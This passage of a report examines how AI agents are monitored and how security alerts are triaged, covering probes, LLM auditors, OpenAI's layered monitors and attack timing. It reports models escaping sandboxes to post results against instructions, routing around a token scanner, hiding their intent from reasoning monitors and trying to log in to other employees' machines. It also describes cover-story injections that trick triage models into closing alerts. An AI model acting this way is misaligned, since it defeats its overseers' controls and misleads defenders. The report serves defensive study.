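To compute w·h, the probe multiplies each activation in h by its weight in w and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and the rest of the formula turns it into a probability. For a layer with 8,000 activations, this takes about 8,000 multiplications, while a large model needs billions to produce each token. A probe can therefore score every token as the model writes it, with almost no delay.

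Probes may detect signs of trouble before the agent's behaviour changes. Dubey, whose detector uses only outside measurements, concedes that activations work better for anyone who has access to them. Companies that rent a model depend on the provider to run the probes. Developers also have to fit a new probe for each model, because the same activation can mean different things in different models. A probe may still miss misbehaviour unlike the examples it was trained on, and its score comes with no explanation. An agent may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens in a run, which gives a probe many chances to raise a false alarm. A probe's alarm is therefore more useful as a reason to look closer than as proof of an attack.

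### Language models as judges

The best way to detect the theft of the customer list is to compare the agent's actions with the employee's request, which was only for a summary. A language model acting as a judge can make that comparison. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) presents an auditor that does this while the harness holds back an action. The auditor receives the task, the agent's recent steps and reasoning, and the pending action. It then labels the action benign, suspicious or malicious and cites the records behind its decision. One malicious label or three suspicious ones are enough to flag the run.

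The test used recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a set of simulated workplace tasks in which agents may do harm because someone asks them to or because they are careless. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o, and the auditor was the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.5. When it audited every action, it detected 81.5% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. Each audit used nearly 6,000 tokens, mostly input. That typically takes a model a few seconds, so waiting for an audit before every action noticeably slows the agent.

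Anthropic's safeguards sometimes blocked the audit requests, mostly when the records contained malicious activity. Zhang and colleagues counted each blocked request as a detection, which is a fail-closed policy. Anyone who uses a commercial model as a judge has to decide in advance how to count refusals.

Judges and baselines make different mistakes. Dubey also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge, and it caught 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy steps or runs. In one set of runs, it found every case of goal drift but only 18% of the cases in which Dubey had corrupted the agent's context. The baseline caught all of those corrupted cases, although it did badly on wrong documents elsewhere. These results support using both, but a judge built on a current model would probably do better.

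A judge can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that models often openly stated their intention to cheat, and that another language model could flag it. But penalising such thoughts during training did not stop most of the misbehaviour, and the models learned to hide their intent.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the UK government's AI testing body, warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops. It is therefore risky for a judge to rely on reasoning alone.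 A model has to act to steal a file, whatever it writes, and the harness or the kernel can record that action.

### Why permitted actions can add up to an attack

The agent is allowed to take each step in the theft of the customer list. It can download the list because the employee has access to it, and agents connect to unfamiliar addresses whenever they browse the web. The harm comes from combining the two actions, so a check that considers each one separately has to either forbid one of them or allow the theft.

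The harness can record that a session has accessed confidential data and inspect any later transfer more closely. Zhang and colleagues call this a sequence rule, because it depends on both the pending action and an earlier one. Sequence rules are nearly as fast as ordinary rules, but someone has to think of each combination beforehand. A run of 300 actions contains 44,850 pairs and over four million groups of three, so no list of rules will cover them all.

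A combination can also span several agents. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a phishing email claimed to come from a trusted mail server. An agent that sorted security alerts accepted the claim and passed it on, and another agent then prepared to add the sender to a list of approved addresses. Editing that list is routine, but the auditor recognised the attack because it could trace the edit back to the email. It blocked the change before any quarantined mail went out.

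OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the same problem without an outside attacker. The company had given some staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods. It asked the model to improve a public benchmark and post the results only in the company's Slack chat. The model instead followed the benchmark's instructions for contributors, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and made the submission. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

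In another case, a scanner blocked one of the model's attempts because it contained an access token. The model then reached the same result through steps that the scanner allowed, and wrote openly that it was trying to get past the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, but the sequence made the purpose clear.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads everything the agent has done so far in the session (its trajectory) and looks for signs that the model is working around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to review it. When OpenAI recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than the old ones, though the company published no rates.

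OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as low severity. In one case, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. On an ordinary company network, a SOC would want to investigate that as possible movement by an intruder, so the low rating is debatable.

Monitoring a trajectory takes more computation as the run gets longer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps of 500 tokens each. Reading the finished record once means processing half a million tokens, but rereading everything after each step means processing 250 million. Rereading after every hundredth step brings the total to under three million, and reusing stored computations would reduce the work further. However, with the longer interval, an attack can run for up to 100 steps before the next check.

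### Cheap checks first

Security teams can reduce the compute required by running a lightweight detector on every action and a more compute-intensive one only on the actions the first flags. The average compute per action is then the compute the first detector uses, plus the share of actions it flags multiplied by the compute the second uses. Because the second detector never examines an attack that the first one misses, the first has to be very sensitive, even if most of its alarms are false.

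Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off by placing a gate of fixed rules in front of their auditor. At the start, the gate selected every action that could change something or send information out. Another copy of the language model then rewrote the gate's rules and the auditor's instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed attacks and false alarms from 80 runs. The researchers accepted a revision only if it improved this score:

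J = TPR − FPR − 0.1 × C/C₀

TPR is the share of unsafe runs detected, FPR is the false positive rate, measured per run, and C/C₀ is the token cost relative to the starting version. Halving the cost was therefore worth as much as detecting another five percentage points of unsafe runs. They then tested the result on 149 other runs:

| Set-up | Unsafe runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
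|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned gate cut token use by 69% and halved the false alarms, but it also lowered the detection rate by nearly nine percentage points. For a company with 100,000 similar runs a day, the gate would save over three billion tokens a day. Whether the saving is worth the extra missed attacks depends on what the agents can damage.

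Full auditing caught ten unsafe runs that the gated version missed. In five of them, the gate had let the decisive action through without an audit. Two of those actions were browser clicks that the log identified only by a number, not by the button's text, so the gate could not identify what the agent was clicking. Better telemetry would help more than better rules in those two cases. In the other five runs, the auditor examined the relevant actions but was too lenient.

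The results also varied a lot between sets of runs. The tuned version detected 95% of the unsafe runs used for tuning, but 78% in a validation set and 72.8% in the final test. It flagged 24.2% of the safe runs in the validation set, about four times the rate in the final test. The validation set had only 33 safe runs and the final test had 68, so chance may explain part of the gap. Nobody in these recordings was trying to evade this gate, and an attacker who tried would probably lower its detection rate further.

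A gate can also make some decisions itself. In *HARDE*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a harness with a trigger that allows an action, blocks it or sends it to a language model for inspection. If the inspection finds a risk, a feedback module can change the action or give the agent guidance so that it can continue its legitimate task. The researchers scored each design by the share of cases in which the attack failed and the agent finished its work. They required both because a harness that blocks every action would stop the attacks but also keep the agent from doing its work.

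To improve the design, an AI agent first tried changes to the trigger, the monitor and the feedback module separately to see what each did. It then used those results to revise one module at a time. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which the agent also has a harmful hidden objective, the attack failed in 39% of cases without a defence and in 98% with the optimised harness. Simply running the monitor at every step stopped all the attacks. On AgentDyn, where the attacks arrive through tool results, agents with the optimised harness completed 93.7% of their tasks, compared with 92.5% for undefended agents.

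The best design depended on the monitor model. Tuning advice from one monitor model lowered performance when applied to another. Like Dubey's baseline, a staged detector needs retuning when the models change.

### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI monitors its own models on a large scale with staged detection, in which each stage uses more computation than the last. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes activation probes that score every token a model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the agent's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity for signs of data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

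OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models, though this varies a lot between workloads. A probe adds very little computation per token, so most of the overhead presumably comes from the language models that investigate. The figure concerns internal research, and OpenAI won't charge customers for the overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

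OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from October, sets out the system in four layers. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a news report on that account, gives more detail:

- **Layer 0:** Activation probes look for concerning patterns. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even at the price of false alarms.
- **Layer 1:** A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had.
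- **Layer 2:** An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code in a sandbox to check evidence.
- **Layer 3:** For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the history with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person.

OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. It therefore also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the activity that the probes didn't flag. This gives a rough measure of how much the probes miss. If reviewers found two real problems in that sample, the best estimate would be about 40 problems in all the unflagged activity.

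According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, OpenAI's most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and error) and its internal use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1 because of the probes' sensitivity. The language model must therefore review everything in these workloads, which makes monitoring more thorough but also more expensive.

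The reviews also now happen sooner after an agent acts. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reported that in March, OpenAI's monitor read its coding agents' sessions after they had ended. By October it reviewed them at the end of each turn (when the agent hands control back to the user) and whenever the agent summarised its earlier work to save space. The company was moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes.

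How much a monitor catches also depends on the model it is built on. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more than those built on two other versions of GPT-5.6. Diario TI notes that OpenAI wrote the monitoring instructions with Sol in mind, which accounts for part of the difference.

OpenAI's monitoring system takes minutes to reach a decision, even though its probes work in a fraction of a second. The most urgent alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a case in September in which a model in training found a way to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That was soon enough to investigate during the training run, but an agent can upload a customer list in seconds. The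 monitoring doesn't hold each action for approval, so OpenAI relies on sandboxes and network restrictions to prevent quick theft.

False alarms also limit how quickly people can respond. Diario TI reports that only alerts from the most advanced training runs can page staff at any hour. Alerts from most other work page them only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for its internal Codex traffic.

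## Why most alerts can be false even when a detector is accurate

Suppose a company's agents make 10 million tool calls a day, of which 100 are malicious. The company's detector catches 99% of the malicious calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). Every day it raises 99 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alerts point to real attacks. This share, called the detector's precision, is so low because harmless calls outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one.

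### Precision and base rates

The base rate, π, is the share of all events that are attacks. Out of N events, πN are attacks, and a detector that catches a share R of them raises RπN true alerts. The other (1 − π)N events are harmless, and a false positive rate of F produces F(1 − π)N false alerts. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π))

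This is Bayes' rule applied to alerts. With the company's base rate and a detector that catches 99% of attacks, precision depends on the false positive rate as follows:

| False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

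The company would need a false positive rate near 0.001%, a hundredth of its current rate, for half of its alerts to be real. Detecting every attack would barely help, because it would add only one true alert a day.

Stefan Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to computer security. He imagined a small network that recorded 100,000 events a day, two of which were intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected the problem to persist because faster computers would produce more records, while intrusions would not increase at the same rate. Tool calls by AI agents also add to the number of records.

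The same formula explains why a detector's precision in a published test can be misleading. Researchers usually test on a far higher share of attacks or failures than a company would see. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 87% of the test runs had failed, and the detectors' precision was around 97% or higher. One of them caught 63% of failures with a false positive rate of 10%. Its precision would be 25% if 5% of runs failed, and 6% if 1% did. For this reason, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI agents, calculates precision at a realistic base rate instead of the test set's own. The gated auditor that Zhang and colleagues tuned wrongly flagged 5.9% of safe runs. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe, only about 1% of its flags would be right.

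A detector's false positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per call or per session. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe for tool calls that leak information, with a nominal false positive rate of 5% per call. At least one call was flagged in 59% of episodes. This was lower than the roughly 69% expected if flags were independent, because flags tended to occur in the same episodes. A team that pauses a whole session at the first flag therefore has to set its threshold based on the per-session rate.

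### What a second signal adds

A team can raise precision by acting only when two signals agree. Suppose the company adds a second detector that is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently. It flags 98 of the 99 attacks that the first one caught, but only 10 of the 10,000 false alerts. Precision rises from 1% to about 91%, but the company misses one more attack.

Each signal multiplies the odds of an attack by R/F, which is 990 here. The odds start at 1 to 100,000, rise to about 1 to 100 after one signal, and reach about 10 to 1 after two.

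The calculation assumes that a harmless call that fooled the first detector is no more likely than any other harmless call to fool the second. If it is more likely, much of the gain disappears:

| Share of the first detector's false alerts that the second also flags | False alerts left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 10 | 91% |
| 1% | 100 | 49% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1% |

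Alerts from one agent session are rarely independent, because a single unusual request can cause all of them. In July 2026, the security company Elastic investigated a Claude Code session on a developer's Mac. The session sent login details to a temporary public address, opened a tunnel that exposed a program on the laptop to the internet, and installed a background job to keep everything running after a restart. It triggered rules about unusual connections, persistence, process discovery and programs started by AI tools. Elastic still couldn't tell whether this was a developer managing a dashboard remotely or something more serious. One harmless project could have caused every alert, so the number of alerts doesn't help distinguish between the two.

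Combining signals helps more when they come from different systems and record different parts of an attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured this in a simulated company with 35 kinds of log, about 415,000 events a day and 26 types of attack. Signature rules detected 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alerts a day. When Canale ranked each detector's alerts by score and allowed only ten false alerts a day, the signature rules detected none of the attacks.

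Combining signals worked much better. Canale gave each person, device or program a risk score r, and each new signal with weight w raised it:

new r = 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w)

Two signals with a weight of 0.5 raise the risk from zero to 0.75. To keep noisy rules from dominating, Canale set each signal's weight to w = s / (1 + f/10), where s is the signal's score and f is the number of times its rule fires each day. A signal with a score of 0.8 has a weight of 0.67 if its rule fires twice a day, but only 0.05 if the rule fires 150 times. This formula produced 30 false alerts a day, compared with 290 under a milder discount, and still detected 62% of attacks.

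Canale then passed part of each risk score to connected people, devices and programs, so evidence from a laptop also counted against its owner's account. With the same signals and ten false alerts a day, this raised detection of attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems from 62% to 81%. For attacks within one layer, detection rose only from 63% to 66%.

These results are close to a best case, because the simulated company logged everything and had complete tables linking people to devices. On attack types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules, the best version's detection rate fell from 97% to 30%. Canale also tested the detectors on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which came from a single source and had no such tables. There, they found simulated intruders only once while staying within the limit on false alerts.

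### Agents' ordinary work looks like an intrusion

A detector's false positive rate depends on what people and programs normally do, and agents are changing that. Many detection rules flag actions that ordinary users rarely take, such as searching through files, starting shells or reading stored credentials. A coding agent does all of these as part of its work.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined a week of records from Windows machines in June. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the cases in which Sophos' software blocked something an agent had started. One common trigger was a browsing skill that decrypts the browser's saved credentials so that an agent can use websites. In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from Python's official site with `certutil`, then tried `bitsadmin` when Sophos' software blocked the first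 attempt. Intruders often misuse both of these Windows tools. Trying another method after a block used to be a good sign of a human intruder, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

Exempting agents from these rules would be a mistake, because an intruder could then work through an agent. Some of the behaviour is also risky no matter who does it. Sophos considers the browsing skill almost certainly benign, yet thinks the rule should block it. The company describes the overall shift as "not large yet". It published shares of alerts, not totals, so its figures don't show how much extra work agents create.

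CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), published in August, suggests a bigger change, with AI agents triggering detection leads at 2.5 times the rate people do. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior* (2026) dates that figure to the first quarter of 2026. A lead is activity that CrowdStrike's software selects for further analysis, not a confirmed attack. The report gives totals of 14 million leads a day and 36,000 customer notifications a year, or about one notification per 140,000 leads. A CrowdStrike announcement instead gives 14 million leads a year, which would mean one notification per 390 leads. By either count, very few leads result in a warning to a customer.

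It isn't clear what the 2.5 figure measures. CrowdStrike's press release (2026) says that leads triggered by agents grew at 2.5 times the rate of those triggered by people, which doesn't tell us which group is larger. None of these accounts states how much activity came from agents and how much from people, so an agent's typical action may be no more suspicious than a person's. CrowdStrike sells detection products, including one for agents, and gains if customers worry about agents. The figure is decent evidence that agents give analysts more leads to sort through, but not that agents are attacking more.

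### Alert fatigue

People stop trusting an alarm that is usually wrong. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. In the example of the company with 10 million tool calls, 99% of alerts are false. At five minutes per alert, checking them all would take more than 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

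Real security teams face similar numbers. *CORTEX* (2025) describes operations centres that receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, and cites estimates of the share that are false ranging from 40% to nearly 99%. Some of that spread probably comes from different definitions of a false alert, because a rule can correctly match the behaviour it was written for even when that behaviour is legitimate. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports measurements from one large operation, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

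Attackers can benefit from frequent false alarms. Axelsson repeats old advice that the best time to get past a building's alarm is during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. An intruder whose actions resemble those of a busy coding agent has a similar advantage.

As a company grows, false alerts become a bigger problem even if its detectors stay equally accurate. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's people and traffic by ten but still allowed only ten false alerts a day, detection by one of the better systems fell from 62% to 32%. Detection cost less than $0.0003 per million events, so computing power was not the constraint.

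### Letting language models sort the alerts

A language model can read every alert and close the ones that look harmless. Passing on a false alert wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time. Closing a true one is much worse, because the attack may get no further investigation.

Models can distinguish real attacks from false alerts well when given the right evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified all 50 real attacks and 46 of 50 false alerts. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, correctly classified 75% of the same alerts and 51.4% of a smaller set. But the benchmark supplied a relevant network recording with each alert, whereas analysts usually have to find the evidence themselves.

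Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested that harder task in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, search access to a company's logs and asked it to investigate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. They tried five common ways of organising its work, such as having it run several investigations and take a majority vote. The five versions missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

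The main problem was how the model interpreted searches that found nothing. One version dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but 30.3% when at least one search returned records. An empty result may only mean the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to review its own decision increased its errors. In one version, the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79.

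The five versions also tended to miss the same attacks. All five missed the same 26 attacks, compared with about nine expected if they had missed attacks independently. Running several copies of the same model is therefore a weaker safeguard than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among agents with separate roles. One agent investigates and commits to a verdict, a second challenges that verdict without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a judge decides or asks for more evidence. The judge needs stronger grounds to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

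Attacks made up 18% of that sample, and the system wrongly passed on 12 of 1,022 harmless alerts to analysts, or about 1.2%. At that error rate, if only 0.01% of alerts came from attacks, as in the survey's large operation, fewer than 1% of the alerts it passed on would be real. The system would still be very useful, because analysts would read about 118 alerts for each attack instead of 10,000.

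Newer models still close alerts about real attacks. When Canale had models sort alerts that combined several signals, the models removed about 90% of the false alerts. But Gemini 4 also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier stages had detected (31%), and a smaller Gemini model did so for 17 (44%).

Attackers can push these numbers up by writing excuses into fields they control, such as a program's name or the reason given for a change. In Canale's tests, plain instructions to classify an alert as harmless rarely worked. Cover stories worked better, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent fix. An attacker who could see the smaller model's verdicts and retry got it to close 56% of the attacks it had not already closed, within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, the attacker succeeded in 17% of cases on the first attempt, and three more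 attempts did not raise that rate.

Training a model specifically for triage can also make it miss more attacks. Canale used reinforcement learning on a small model that had wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types it had never seen. After each of six training runs, it wrongly closed more of them, between 43% and 86%. The reward may have caused this, because closing an alert earned a higher expected reward whenever the chance of an attack was below 40%. In a real queue, the chance would be below 40% for almost any alert.

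The most effective protection in Canale's study was a fixed limit on which alerts the model could close. The riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it reported at least 90% confidence. Of 127 detected attacks, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the other 25 attacks. On three newly generated simulations, the same system lost four detected attacks, including two of types that Canale had kept out of the tuning.

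## How fast attacks move and how much time a response has

An analyst who finds the one real alert among a hundred still has to act on it before the attacker finishes. The time available depends on how fast attackers work and what the defenders are trying to prevent.

### Time-based security

The security writer Winn Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, turned this race into an inequality. A defence holds if

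P > D + R

P is the time an attacker needs to get through the protection and do harm, D is the time defenders need to detect the attack, and R is the time they need to respond after detecting it.

People who guard buildings reason the same way. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military handbook, advises designers to make a building's barriers delay an intruder for as long as the guards take to arrive. It counts the delay only from when a sensor first detects the intruder, so a strong fence with no alarm on it adds nothing to the total. Likewise, a firewall that takes an intruder a week to get past gives a company no time to respond if nobody notices the attempt.

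In a later article, Schwartau argues that nobody can measure the protection time P for a computer network and that defenders should assume it is zero. The exposure time, during which the attacker can work freely, is then the detection time D plus the reaction time R. In Schwartau's example, a detection system notices an intrusion in 10 seconds, notifying someone takes two minutes, that person needs five minutes to get to a place where they can act, and fixing the problem takes another two minutes. The exposure time is 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

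Detection takes less than 2% of this total. Replacing the 10-second detector with one that works in a millisecond would still leave the attacker with nine minutes. Letting software respond would save more time because it removes the seven minutes spent finding a person.

### How fast intruders move

The value of P depends on which harm the defenders want to prevent, and companies that investigate break-ins measure the time to different events. CrowdStrike (2026), in the announcement of its *Global Threat Report*, gives breakout times, measured from an intruder's first access to the first move to another machine. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) measures the time until data leaves the company, and KBI Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) describes the sample more exactly. Mandiant, Google's incident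 response business, measures how soon the criminals who break in hand their access to another group (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports how common these hand-offs are.

| Source | What the clock measures | Result | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, February | First access to first move to another machine | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | Criminal intrusions in 2025, number not given |
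| CrowdStrike, August | Takeover of an account to theft of data | Under 5 minutes | Observed intrusions that began with a deceptive phone call |
| Palo Alto Networks | First access to theft of data | 72 minutes for the fastest quarter, down from 285 | Over 750 incidents, October 2024 to September 2025 |
| Mandiant | First access to hand-off | Median of 22 seconds, down from over 8 hours in 2022 | Hand-offs, which occurred in 9% of 2025 investigations |
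| Mandiant | First access to detection | Median of 14 days, up from 11 | Investigations in 2025 |

The August figure is from CrowdStrike's threat hunting report, as summarised by Expert Insights. CrowdStrike's February announcement also mentions an intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of first access.

Average breakout times are a poor guide to how fast a defence has to be. Suppose five intruders break out after 2, 4, 8, 16 and 115 minutes. The average is 29 minutes, but a team that always responds in 20 minutes stops only the last intruder. CrowdStrike's announcement gives neither the median nor the spread, so readers can't work out from it how many intrusions a 20-minute response would have stopped.

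Palo Alto Networks attributes the 72-minute figure to "the fastest cases", so it isn't a typical time. If it marks the boundary of the fastest quarter, theft took longer in the other three quarters of cases.

Mandiant's 22 seconds is the time between one group breaking in and handing the access to another, not a breakout time. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the initial infection, so the hand-off happens almost at once. The second group may still wait hours before doing anything. Kutscher's advice is still sound. A team that sees a minor malware alert should treat it as a warning of a more serious intrusion and clean up before anyone uses the access.

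Many intruders aren't in a hurry. The median time to detection was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean workers who had taken IT jobs at the companies they were exploiting. In those cases D is far larger than everything else in the inequality, so a faster response would have changed almost nothing.

These figures mostly describe attacks by people using scripts and ready-made malware. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both attribute much of the recent acceleration to AI, but neither compares intrusions that used AI with those that didn't. Kutscher does not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and blames most of them on ordinary human and systemic failures. Kutscher's explanation is more convincing for 2025, because criminals can shorten a hand-off from hours to seconds just by installing the malware earlier.

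### Attacks that use AI agents

By late 2026 there was better evidence of attacks run partly by AI agents, though only from individual cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes* (2026) describes Microsoft's investigation of a break-in at an internet provider. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, a framework in which AI agents carry out the steps of an intrusion. They were querying subscriber records seven minutes after the first activity that Microsoft detected, and within 13 minutes had placed remote-control scripts on three more servers. When a firewall or similar obstacle blocked their outgoing connections, they diagnosed the problem and found another route within minutes.

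Microsoft regards that quick workaround as strong evidence of AI because nobody could have scripted it in advance, but it doesn't claim that the agents worked entirely alone. The seven minutes start at the first activity Microsoft could see, and the attackers may have got in earlier.

ARTEX, a similar framework, appeared on GitHub in July. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that an agent took five minutes to go from searching GitHub for exposed credentials to taking data from a company's Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys.

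Speed alone doesn't prove that an agent was involved. In October, a group that Microsoft links to China used ARTEX in an attack through ConnectWise, which supplies software to IT service firms. The attackers used stolen application credentials to sign in to customers' systems more than 200 times in under four minutes. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the security firm Huntress saw the attack move through customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart. Huntress took this as a sign of "a script working from a target list", and a conventional program could have done this part of the attack in 2010.

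A fast attack can also begin slowly. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intruder who used two stolen application accounts in a company's cloud. One account spent about 15.5 hours exploring, with over 300 successful operations. The other then made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, mostly within about seven minutes. Microsoft infers from the timing that software carried out the attack. A team that noticed the exploration would have had most of a day to respond, instead of about seven minutes from the first deletion. Locks that the company had placed on some resources also blocked part of the deletion, which increased P without any need for detection.

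Speed also makes attackers easier to notice. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observes that attack frameworks of this kind "trade stealth for speed", according to Help Net Security, because they generate heavy traffic and touch almost everything they find. The group behind the ConnectWise attack also guessed passwords at up to 2,900 attempts a minute. It made more than 151,000 attempts, all of which failed, and account lockouts stopped almost 98% of them. An attack like this shortens D as well as P, which may give defenders an advantage. The NCSC warns that this advantage could disappear once someone builds a framework designed to stay hidden.

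In a summary of its annual report, Microsoft (2026) describes the volume of AI-run attacks as low and notes that people still direct most complex intrusions. The NCSC has not published an average attack speed, but it warns that attackers can now find in minutes weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years (reported in UA.News, *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*).

### What vendors gain from alarming numbers

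CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Google and Microsoft all sell products that promise a faster response, and short attack times give customers a good reason to buy them. CrowdStrike concludes in its announcement that security teams must "operate faster than the adversary to win". Palo Alto Networks urges customers to use AI to contain threats "at machine speed". Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) refers to AI compressing parts of an attack "from days to seconds", but those parts could be anything from writing a phishing email to stealing a database.

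The companies' samples also over-represent serious cases, because customers call incident responders when something has gone badly wrong. An attack that a simple control stopped in its first minute rarely enters the statistics. Each company also chooses which figures to emphasize. Mandiant's investigations produced both the 22-second hand-off and the 14-day wait for detection, which suggest very different spending plans.

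The general trend is probably real despite this. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* (2026) reports that the NCSC, which has no product to sell, found that AI makes attacks easier, faster and cheaper. But the NCSC puts more weight on old weaknesses, such as default passwords and exposed systems. Even Palo Alto Networks found that misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage materially helped the attacker in over 90% of its cases. Fixing these weaknesses gives defenders more time or prevents the attack, and may cost less than a faster response.

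### Three races against the clock

The older "1-10-60" target gives a security team one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to contain it. The total is 60 or 71 minutes, because the usual wording doesn't make clear whether the sixty minutes include the other eleven. CrowdStrike began promoting the target in the late 2010s, when the company put the average breakout time at about two hours. A team that met the target would have contained the average intruder before breakout then, but would be at least half an hour too late for the more recent average of 29 minutes.

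The same team would do better at preventing data theft than at confining the intruder to one machine. Even 71 minutes is just under the 72 minutes that Palo Alto Networks reports for data theft in the fastest quarter of intrusions. The target is therefore no longer fast enough to prevent a breakout, but meeting it could still prevent theft in many intrusions.

A 27-second breakout leaves no time to consult anyone. If detection takes 10 seconds, software has 17 seconds to isolate the machine, and Schwartau's two minutes for notifying a person would be too long. But a breakout is seldom the attacker's final aim. If the theft begins four minutes in, software that cuts off both machines after one minute is too late to stop the breakout but still protects the data.

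A single tool call can be faster than any of this. In the earlier example of the poisoned proposal, the customer list was 2 megabytes, which takes about 0.16 seconds to upload at 100 megabits per second. The record of the upload may not reach a detector in that time. Once the file has left, the company can revoke the agent's credentials and ask the receiving service to delete the copy, but it can't take back what the attacker has already read. To keep the list private, the company has to stop the tool call before the harness carries it out.

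### What each timescale allows

| Time | Typical response | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
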